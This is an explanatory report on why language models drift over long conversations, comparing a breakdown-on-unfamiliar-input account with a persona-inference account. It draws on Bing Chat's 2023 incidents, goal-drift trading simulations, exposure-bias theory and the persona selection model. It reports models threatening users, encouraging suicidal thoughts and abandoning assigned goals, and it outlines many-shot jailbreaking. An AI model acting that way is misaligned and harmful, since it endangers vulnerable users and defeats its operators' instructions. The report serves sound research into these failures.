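# Is long-context drift in language models a failure on unfamiliar input or correct inference from context?

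## What drift is and how the two readings explain it

A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code run on one. Late in a long conversation or task, a language model often behaves differently from how it did at the start. Its tone may change, it may pursue a different goal from the one it was given, or it may make more mistakes. Researchers call this drift. One explanation is that the model fails because a very long conversation is unlike the text it was trained on. Another is that the model is working as trained, inferring from the text so far which character or situation it is continuing.

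Both explanations appear in a blog post that Microsoft published in February 2023, about a week after it opened a preview of chat in its Bing search engine. Some early users had received threats from the chatbot. Its messages to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, during a two-hour conversation included declarations of love and claims that he did not love his wife. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* linked the problems to sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two causes. The first was that "Very long chat sessions can confuse the model on what questions it is answering". The second was that the chatbot sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages, which led to a style that its makers had not intended. Microsoft thought this took a lot of prompting. Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) quoted the point about tone and dated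 the statement to 15 February.

Microsoft then capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one user question and one reply as a turn. Its post *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* told users to clear the conversation after each session so that the model would not "get confused", and did not mention tone. The cap could not show whether length or tone was the cause, because five turns also leave a user little room to build up a tone for the model to reflect. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, combined the two explanations when he said that the further a user teases the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality (Fortune, 2023). By April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) called the problem "conversational drift" and still listed the limit on turns as the remedy.

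Microsoft later relaxed the cap, and in August 2024 it removed the last setting that let users reach the original model. Agents now work through sessions of thousands of steps. The ambiguity in the 2023 post remains, and understanding why it is hard to resolve requires knowing what a model does when it writes a reply.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, written *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). The surrounding software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this for each token of the reply.

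The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. That text contains many kinds of speaker, and predicting it well means predicting each of them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an ability to play different characters by predicting what each might say. Such a character, with its traits and habits, is called a persona.

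In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into a product by training it further on example conversations and on rewards that often come from a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Some also train it using a written specification of good conduct. This gives the model a default persona, the Assistant, which is helpful, honest, harmless and able to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues conclude from their measurements that post-training steers a model towards this persona but "only loosely tethers" it there.

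A model's context is everything it reads before producing the next token. It usually opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or the company that runs the service. The user's messages and the model's replies follow in order. An agent, a model that can run programs, search or edit files, also receives the output of those tools. In 2023, Bing Chat sent the model the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the system prompt (which Microsoft called the metaprompt) and the top search results. When a present-day coding agent's context grows too long, its software replaces the older part with a summary in a step called compaction.

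A model's weights usually don't change during a conversation, so apart from randomness in sampling tokens, any difference between its behavior at turn 1 and at turn 100 must come from the context. Much of that context is the model's own writing. Markers separate the user's words from the model's, but the model processes them all as one sequence, including its earlier replies, good or bad, each time it writes a new one. Both explanations of drift accept this, but one attributes drift to the context being long and unfamiliar, and the other to what the context contains.

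### Changes of persona, of goal and of error rate

In this report, drift means a change in a model's behaviour over a long interaction, away from its initial behaviour or instructions. It covers at least three phenomena, which researchers measure differently and which may not share a cause.

**Persona drift** is a change in the character the model presents. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it as gradual movement away from the personality the provider specified. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it as divergence from an assigned role. These definitions differ when the assigned role is not the Assistant. For example, if a user asks a model to play a surly innkeeper and it is offering cheerful help again after forty turns, it has drifted from its assigned role but returned to the personality its provider intended.

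Most of the harmful cases go in the other direction. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Its internal activity moved away from the pattern typical of the Assistant, and it ended by encouraging suicidal thoughts. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) report milder changes. They copied the context at various points in real coding sessions and asked the model an unrelated question at the end of each copy. In a fresh chat, a model asked for its favourite programming language may reply that it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it may answer "Python" and give reasons. Ding and colleagues count this as drift in how the model observably replies and do not claim that an inner persona has changed. They also found that the shift was often present at the earliest point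 they measured and did not build up from there, so drift is not always gradual, although the usual definition says it is.

**Goal drift** is a change in what an agent's actions serve. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio under a system prompt that set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they held. The models then received news items and stakeholder emails that favoured profit, but never a direct order to change the goal. Some stocks suited one goal and some the other, so drift could be measured from the trades. If an agent put 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks in a run without pressure and 60% in a run with it, its drift score was 0.2. In runs where the agent was first given a temporary goal, a separate score measured its failure to sell the stocks left over from that phase. Here too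 "goal" describes behaviour, and Arike and colleagues say they make no claims about the model's internal states.

All four of their models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree, although the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed practically no drift over 30 steps under the same kind of pressure. But several of them did drift when their context contained a bad example, a trading history they took over from a weaker model that had already strayed from its goal.

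**A rising error rate** is the simplest kind of drift. It is also the easiest to confuse with something else, because long tasks fail often even when nothing drifts. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and can never repair a mistake, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *pᵗ*. Its chance of success falls to a level *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. The model therefore has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%. Drift in the error rate means that *p* falls as the task goes on.

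Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's error rate rises over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they ran in this test, was near perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of error. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell, so a constant error rate could not fully explain the result.

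Part of the fall came from self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors. Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering, often called thinking models, did not show the effect. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter that went up by one at each step, and the counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed. The paper attributes the difference to the total needing a lookup and a two-digit addition every turn, while the counter only needs one added.

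### The breakdown reading and the inference reading

On the breakdown reading, drift is failure on inputs unlike those seen in training. The model learned to be the Assistant, follow its instructions and add correctly in certain kinds of context, and it may not do so in other kinds. Such unfamiliar contexts are called off-distribution, meaning that they have little or no probability under the model's training distribution. Whether a long conversation is off-distribution depends on the level of description, because its exact sequence of tokens can be new even when the kind of conversation is familiar.

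On the inference reading, a drifting model is inferring, as it was trained to, which character or situation the context implies. At turn 100 the model predicts a likely continuation, just as it did at turn 1, but with far more evidence about what it is continuing. Post-training makes the Assistant the likely speaker at the start, but later text can outweigh that. The idea has roots in simulator theory, which treats a language model as playing characters. *Attractor States* traces a version of it to a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

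The two causes Microsoft gave only roughly match these readings. Confusion about which question to answer is a failure, but Microsoft did not attribute it to unfamiliar input. Reflecting the user's tone fits the inference reading more closely, since angry messages in ordinary text tend to get angry replies.

Some proposed mechanisms fall between the two readings. Transformers, the networks behind these models, use a process called attention to determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports a hypothesis from Li and colleagues (2024) that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation around it grows. This is a breakdown account in that length alone causes the drift. It explains well why a model stops playing the innkeeper, but it explains less well why the models Lu and colleagues studied drifted away from the Assistant in conversations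 that had no system prompt. Those conversations also ran to 15 turns at most, and the drift that Li and colleagues measured appeared within eight, so a defender of the breakdown reading has to explain what is unfamiliar about such short conversations.

An experimenter can test the two readings by varying length and content separately. If the context is padded with neutral filler that has no bearing on the character or the task, the breakdown reading predicts more drift as the padding grows. The inference reading predicts little change, since filler is no evidence for one character over another. If the length stays fixed but the content changes, with fifty wrong answers in place of fifty right ones or hostile messages in place of polite ones, the inference reading predicts that behaviour will follow the content, with more errors after errors and more hostility after hostility. The breakdown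 reading in its simple form predicts about the same drift in both versions and doesn't explain why the drift would take one direction over another. The inference reading also allows for drift in a short context if the evidence there is strong enough.

Neither test fully separates the two readings. Filler can be strange text itself. A page of one repeated token, for example, resembles ordinary writing less than a long chat does, so drift under padding might come from the padding's oddness rather than its length. A transcript full of wrong answers may also be rarer in training than one full of right answers, so a defender of the breakdown reading could argue that the new content made the context unfamiliar.

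Both readings can be true, either of different cases or of different parts of the same case. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because of context length or because of the model's own past errors, and found that both contributed in the same task. In 2023, Bing's chatbot could have lost track of a user's question and also copied his angry tone.

Even if the inference reading is right about some case, the behaviour may still be unacceptable. "Correct" has several senses, and the weakest is only that the model predicted well. For example, a transcript with forty wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum, so a model that produces one has predicted the transcript accurately but still given a wrong answer.

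In other cases, developers train models to let earlier text change later replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to respond differently to a request that looks harmless on its own if earlier messages contained signs of distress or intent to hurt someone. On OpenAI's internal tests of difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A model that ignored everything before the latest message would not reflect an angry user's earlier tone, but it would also miss those signs.

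## What it means for a long context to be unfamiliar

The breakdown reading holds only if long contexts are off-distribution, meaning improbable under the model's training distribution. Taken literally, that definition covers almost any text longer than a paragraph. Suppose each token has a probability of one half given the tokens before it, which is a generous estimate. A 1,000-token passage then has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so an ordinary newspaper article counts as off-distribution.

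To define an unfamiliar context, we first have to choose how to describe it. Let *P* be the distribution of the training text and *f*(*c*) a description of a context *c*, such as its length or genre. Then *c* is off-distribution at the level *f* if a text drawn from *P* has little or no chance of fitting the description *f*(*c*). The same context can be off-distribution in its length but not in its genre.

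### Four levels of description

At the finest level, the description of a context is its whole string, so nearly every long context is new. One commenter on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used this level of description to argue that models must generalise very far to write well at length. A model's predictions differ slightly from the true distribution of text, *P*. These differences multiply over many tokens, so the model's typical output becomes exponentially less probable under *P* than typical human writing.

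Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time and an imitation of it 89%. In 1,000 tosses, the real coin typically gives 100 tails and the imitation 110. Because the real coin is nine times less likely to land tails than heads, its probability of producing the imitation's typical sequence is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times lower than its probability of producing its own. Yet the imitation is off by only one percentage point at every toss, and the thousandth toss is as good a copy as the first. Another commenter in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* made much the same reply, arguing that the exponential factor is combinatorial and that what matters is whether each next step makes sense. The first commenter mostly agreed. But a model's next step depends on the text so far, while coin tosses are independent, so the low probability of a whole sequence neither shows nor rules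 out that the model's later steps get worse.

The second level is token position. A transformer is given each token's position, usually as a number or as distances between tokens. If the longest training text had 8,000 tokens, position 50,000 is new regardless of which token is there. Training on longer texts removes this kind of novelty.

A third way to describe a context is only by its short stretches, say fifty tokens at a time. By this description, the context is familiar if similar passages occur in training. The fourth and coarsest description is the kind of situation, such as a quarrel or a programmer fixing a bug with a colleague's help.

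Consider a coding session of 300 turns and a newly written novel of 100,000 words, each of which might come to roughly 130,000 tokens.

| Level | Coding session of 300 turns | New long novel |
|---|---|---|
| Whole string | New | New |
| Token positions | Familiar if training included texts this long | Familiar if training included texts this long |
| Short stretches | Mostly familiar: code, error messages, brief requests | Familiar |
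| Kind of situation | Rare in ordinary text, familiar if post-training included long agent tasks | Familiar |

The coding session and the novel don't differ at the first two levels, the newness of the string and the position numbers. If a model follows the novel to its last chapter but drifts in the session, neither level can be the whole reason. Length by itself doesn't make a text harder to continue either. Another LessWrong commenter observed that documents tend to become more modular as they grow, with each section depending less on what came before.

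A model has more than one training distribution, so a context can be familiar from pretraining but not from post-training. Long quarrels, for example, are common in the novels and forum threads used in pretraining, but post-training may have contained few conversations in which an assistant is part of one. The Assistant's habits come mostly from post-training, so it may have little or no practice with a kind of context that the underlying text predictor has seen often. Developers seldom publish either dataset, so outsiders usually have to guess what each contains.

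### The argument from compounding errors

The best-developed argument that long-context drift is a failure on unfamiliar input starts from how models are trained, not from length itself. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the real text before it, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In use, the model reads its own output instead, and researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

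According to the argument, a model also makes occasional small errors, and each one makes the context less like those it was trained on. The model errs more often in such contexts, so the errors accumulate. A coding agent that misremembers a file's name at turn 40 may spend the next fifty turns editing the wrong file and explaining test results that no human programmer's log would contain.

The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's actions change the situations it will meet. For example, recordings of a good driver show the road only from the middle of the lane, so a program trained on them gets unfamiliar input once it moves towards the edge.

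Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert would meet. The learner's expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε, because the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake, each with probability around ε, and that mistake can raise the loss on up to *T* steps. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound on the extra loss is 10 out of a possible 100. It would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred. With *T* = 1,000, the bound is 1,000, the maximum possible, compared with 1 if mistakes did not compound.

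This is a ceiling, and most tasks may sit well below it. But some come close. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1)) / 4ε + 1/2.

The formula describes a chain in which one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip happens to correct the chain. For the same ε and *T*, it gives about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

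The total cost therefore depends on what happens after a mistake. Ross and colleagues also proved a milder bound, *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small. With *u* = 3, the bound in the example above falls from 10 units to 0.3. However, ε must now be the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, lowers that rate by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it should have done in each situation, and training it on the answers.

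Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has applied a simpler version to language models, using the constant-error formula from the previous section, which treats each token as a step and assumes mistakes are never corrected. LessWrong commenters objected that a model writing out its reasoning can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also rejects the formula, and gives most weight to a subset of key tokens rather than treating all tokens alike.

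The same LessWrong discussion contains a good guess about when models should be able to recover from errors. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to carry on past them. Scientific papers rarely show the mistakes made along the way, so a model that learned only from finished papers would have few examples of recovery. On this view, whether an error makes a context off-distribution depends on whether people leave that sort of error, and what they do next, in the written record.

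### Why errors need not compound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a learner trained the way language models are, by raising the probability of the expert's actions, can avoid quadratic growth even without DAgger's extra feedback. They count mistakes by the whole sequence instead of by the step. The learner and expert are in the same situation until they first disagree. So if the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, the chance that the two disagree somewhere is the same on the learner's path as on the expert's. Training limits that chance on the expert's path, and therefore on the learner's too.

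With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then falls short of the expert's expected total reward by at most

8*R* · ln(2|Π|/δ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of recorded sequences, |Π| the number of candidate models and *R* the largest total reward a sequence can earn. The number of steps does not appear. If a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, *R* is 1 and the bound is the same for 100 steps as for 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then *R* = *T* and the bound grows with *T*, still not with *T*².

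This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. They start from a given error rate per step, and a rate of 0.001 allows up to a 10% chance of some mistake within 100 steps. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance of any mistake, which under their conditions need not rise with length. The conditions are demanding. One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly, and the model must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, or |Π| itself grows with length. Human writers also aren't deterministic, and the guarantee improves more slowly with data for experts who vary their choices. For such experts, when every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

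The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly matched their theory. Learners imitated experts at controlling a simulated walking robot and playing an Atari game, over 50 to 500 steps. The gap between learner and expert did not widen on longer tasks, and on the Atari game it shrank slightly. But the gap did grow with length on the one language-like task, where a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, since longer bracket strings need a more complex expert, and a measure of the size of the expert's weights also grew.

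*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) found that errors compound again when no candidate model matches the expert. The paper measures the gap between model and truth by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Even if some available model has a small gap *d*, next-token prediction can settle on one whose gap is on the order of *d* times the sequence length. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.0001 could become 0.01 over 100 tokens and close to the maximum over 10,000. The paper proves that any training objective that adds up a loss token by token has this problem in the worst case. A different estimator avoids it in principle but takes far too much computation.

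No finite network is likely to represent all the text on the internet exactly, so the more pessimistic result probably describes language models better. But both results concern worst cases, so the amount of compounding in a real model has to be measured.

### Measuring exposure bias

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of opening: real text, its own output, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. Severe exposure bias should have made the continuations of real text much better than those of the model's own output, but there was no noticeable difference. Even after shuffled text, the model returned to fairly good prose, which the paper calls self-recovery.

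They then divided the quality score for continuations of real text by the score for continuations of model text, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's own writing did harm. For openings of 20 to 60 words, the ratios ran from 0.998 to 1.008 and grew little or not at all with length. When the openings were shuffled, the ratio on one of the measures rose from 1.06 at 20 words to 1.10 at 60. So the harm from a damaged context can build up with length, but the model's ordinary mistakes did much less harm than shuffling. The model was small by present standards, and 60 words of text is weak evidence about an agent that has been running all day.

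Arora, El Asri and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They found that errors do accumulate as a model writes, that text quality suffers, and that perplexity, the usual score for how well a model predicts real text, does not capture the effect. Their measure separates accumulated harm from ordinary inaccuracy, and *DistillLens* (2026) uses a later version of it for small models trained to copy a larger one. That version adds up the gap between the two models' predictions along text that the small model wrote, then subtracts the total expected if each step had started from the large model's text. Suppose the gap is 0.02 per step on the large model's text but adds up to 3 over 100 steps of the small model's own. Then 2 of the 3 are ordinary inaccuracy, and the remaining 1 comes from the small model continuing from its own output.

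Exposure bias is still a concern when a small model is trained to copy a larger one. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that training a small model only on a larger one's reasoning leaves it increasingly vulnerable to its own stylistic deviations, and errors accumulate quickly. The paper also shows that the larger model gives low probability to the smaller one's wording. This weakens the comparison, because some of the gap between the models may come from the larger one working with unfamiliar text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) makes the strongest form of the breakdown argument, that behaviour "inevitably degenerates into hallucination" where training data gives no support. "Inevitably" is too strong, given that He and colleagues' model recovered from shuffled text. The premise is also weaker for current agents, because post-training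 with rewards has them work from their own output, including their mistakes.

A model's failure on an input does not prove that the input is unfamiliar either. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* describes a simple planning task on which teacher forcing lets a model cheat during training, fitting the data by using clues from the earlier part of the correct answer. Without those clues, the model fails completely, even though the test problems come from the same distribution as the training set.

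### Does length alone do harm?

Errors can compound only after the model has made some. In a more direct version of the breakdown reading, a long input harms performance even when every token in it is correct. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using problems that models solve well when the input is short. They used school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programs (HumanEval) and a task of their own, in which the model is given the values of 50 variables and must add three of them.

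The researchers split each problem into a question and the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence first, then up to 30,000 tokens of filler, then the question. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, to see whether it could still find them.

The first filler was essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Llama 3.1 8B could recite the MMLU problems as reliably after 30,000 tokens as before, at 97%, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63% to 39%. Du and colleagues reported drops of 13.9% to 85% overall. These figures are percentage points, and the largest is Llama's fall from 96% to 11% on the variable task. The range omits some smaller drops, such as Llama's 12.3-point drop on school mathematics.

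Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. In another test, they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence and question stayed together. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, with position numbers 30,000 apart. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens of filler.

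| Model and task | Essays | Blank space | Blank space before evidence | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, variables | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, variables | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
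| Mistral 7B, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Larger commercial models mostly did better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 1 on MMLU and nothing on the variable task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The main exception was Claude Sonnet, which fell 68 points on MMLU, from 82%. The blank space barely hurt the other two models on that task, so it's hard to read the result as a general rule about length.

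Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm, and suggest that the cause is a bias towards certain positions left by training. The first claim goes too far, because their inputs are also strange at different levels of description. Thirty thousand spaces in a row are bizarre at the level of short stretches of text. Masked filler leaves the visible words normal but creates a jump in position numbers that no training document contains. The experiments establish that these strange inputs do harm, but the result may not apply to ordinary long text.

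*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) provides the missing comparison between visible and masked filler. The task was to recall one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", from a long context. With 32,000 tokens of dull but visible filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, still answered almost perfectly. When Liu masked one of these fillers and kept the token positions unchanged, accuracy fell by 46 points. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9% when that text was masked, and 36.0% when the filler was blank space.

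What did hurt recall was competition. Sentences of the same form as the target, some of them giving the river a different code, cut accuracy to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and beyond. The formula for attention suggests why. If the evidence has a relevance score *s*\* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the evidence receives a share

*a*\* = exp(*s*\*) / (exp(*s*\*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)).

In a made-up case where the evidence scores 8 and each of 32,000 neutral tokens scores −6, the evidence gets 97% of the attention. Adding one competing token that also scores 8 cuts that share to 49%. In Liu's trials at shorter lengths, attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in losses, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. A coding session that contains six versions of the same function has many such competing tokens, so the model can pick the wrong version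 even if nothing about the session is off-distribution.

Liu's recall results come from models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the MMLU comparison with visible text stops at 4,096 tokens, so length may still harm reasoning over longer stretches. However, a different kind of test also suggests that length alone does little harm. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many small problems in one prompt and found that success fell as the number of problems grew. Padding each problem with sentences such as "The sky is blue" raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens but left success rates broadly similar. Du and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which already differed widely from one another, so their figures are a poor guide to how much length harms the leading models of late 2026.

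### From lost accuracy to changed character

Even a large loss of accuracy would be only indirect evidence about persona drift. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a model reads that *x*₁ is 100 and *x*₂ equals *x*₁, then 25,000 spaces, then a question that depends on *x*₂. It correctly works out that *x*₂ is 100, but three lines later says it cannot answer because it doesn't have the value of *x*₂. Its reasoning has failed, but it keeps the persona of a patient assistant and still numbers its steps.

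The long context made the model worse at using information it could still find. When Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence and then solve the problem from a fresh, short prompt, its accuracy on GSM8K problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

That kind of failure could explain why the model playing a surly innkeeper goes back to being cheerful and helpful, much as a fading system prompt would, because the prompt is at the start of the context, where Du and colleagues put their evidence. An agent might lose track of its assigned goal in the same way. In these cases the breakdown reading does predict the direction of drift, because the model falls back on whatever it does without the instruction.

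The unfamiliar-input account has much more trouble explaining why a model would take on a new and consistent character. A model's failure at arithmetic after 30,000 spaces gives no reason to expect it to declare love or suddenly start preferring Python. The best defense is that long conversations are off-distribution for post-training in particular, so the model loses the Assistant's habits and falls back on older ones from pretraining. But those older habits consist of predicting what the text so far makes likely, so predicting which character will appear still requires looking at what the context contains, as the inference account does from the start.

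## How a model could infer a character from its context

A reader who opens a novel in the middle can often tell within a few lines what sort of person is speaking and guess how that person will answer the next question. On the view that drift is correct inference from context, a language model does something similar before each token. Pretraining favours this because the kind of person who wrote a document affects which words are likely to come next, and few documents include an explicit description of their author.

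### The simulator and its characters

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay about models such as GPT-3 that were trained only to predict text. *Simulators* argued that people were confusing the simulator with its simulacra. The simulator is the model itself, the fixed rule for predicting the next token. The simulacra are whatever appears when the rule runs, including characters, settings and events.

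The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics and a simulacrum to a student taking an exam. A wrong answer on the exam reflects the student's knowledge, not a flaw in the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong or hostile answer from GPT-3 reflects the character that one prompt produced, and another prompt may produce a character who answers well.

This matters for drift because each new token changes the prompt. janus argued that each token therefore helps determine who speaks next, and objected on those grounds to picturing a model as a collection of recorded people from which the prompt selects one. If janus is right, a character lasts from one page to the next only because the text so far makes it likely to last.

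janus also considered whether someone might be playing all these roles. The writer Gwern had said that people who use GPT for long enough begin to think of it as an agent that only cares about roleplaying. janus replied that an agent with a stake in accurate prediction should try to make text easier to predict, and should resist being switched off. Pretraining gives a model no push towards either, because the model never acts on its own output during pretraining and the process never scores the consequences of its words. janus had seen no evidence of a player and treated it as an unnecessary extra hypothesis.

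That argument applies to pretraining but not to current assistants. In post-training with rewards, the model writes whole replies or carries out whole tasks and is scored on the results. This is the kind of incentive janus found missing in GPT-3.

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, focused on one character, the underspecified Assistant. A comment in the discussion of *the void* repeats that the model is a simulator and the character a simulacrum, and concludes that developers shouldn't teach the Assistant to regard itself as a next-token predictor. One problem with doing so is circularity. If all we know about a character is that it says whatever a model predicts it will say, we have nothing from which to predict what it says.

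An underspecified character should drift most on topics its training covered least. Post-training probably covers requests for dangerous chemicals in detail but hardly touches on favourite programming languages. That would fit the answers about Python in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions.

### What might lie behind the Assistant

The fullest version of the theory is in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They don't claim it is original, and they list janus, nostalgebraist and a 2023 paper on role play by Murray Shanahan and colleagues among their predecessors.

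The formal version of *the persona selection model* begins with a distribution over personas, which the language model learns in pretraining. Post-training updates the part of this distribution that concerns the Assistant. Each example reply raises the weight of the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted it and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can update it further. The post applies this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the context with invented exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests, then makes another. The invented exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with every request.

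Unlike janus, who saw no need for a player, Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is one and describe several possibilities. The right-hand column below adds what each would imply about drift.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | What drift would be |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing with aims of its own; the model only runs the simulation | A change in which character the text implies |
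| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters | A switch that serves some end the mechanism learned in post-training |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | The actor distorting or dropping the part |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant is one character | A development in the plot |
| Shoggoth | An alien agent with goals of its own | The agent dropping its mask |

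The operating-system view is the only one on which drift depends purely on evidence about the character. Marks and colleagues imagine a router in a model that developers have trained to hold users' attention. The router keeps several personas available, estimates whether the user is getting bored, and swaps personas when boredom seems likely. Such a model would drift when the user seemed bored, even if every earlier reply pointed to the same character.

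On the narrative view, a conversation's length could contribute to drift even when the input is familiar. Marks and colleagues mention a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which an assistant is helpful at first and later becomes corrupt. Readers expect such a change well into a story. A model that had learned this convention could drift late in a conversation even if the Assistant's earlier replies showed no sign of corruption.

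*The persona selection model* acknowledges that its observations don't decide between these views. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as though it were metadata in a programming notebook. That looks like the behavior of a text predictor rather than an agent that pursues its goals in every context.

Another test points the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message to continue. The message offered two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and one about poisoning a city's water, and said that a coin toss would decide between them. It broke off just before the result. The model completed it with the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the pretrained model behind Sonnet 4.5 usually gave the two results about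 equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed what the model predicted for a coin, which should have nothing to do with the Assistant's character. This could be because the model itself has preferences, as a believer in the shoggoth can say, or because the Assistant's traits have affected the rest of the simulation, as on the operating-system view.

If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output can eventually turn into text resembling pretraining data. Marks and colleagues describe this as the Assistant persona "breaking down" and the model going back to producing plausible text in no particular voice. So the theory's proponents accept that a strange enough context can make the model drop the Assistant persona without adopting another.

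### How a predictor can identify a hidden concept

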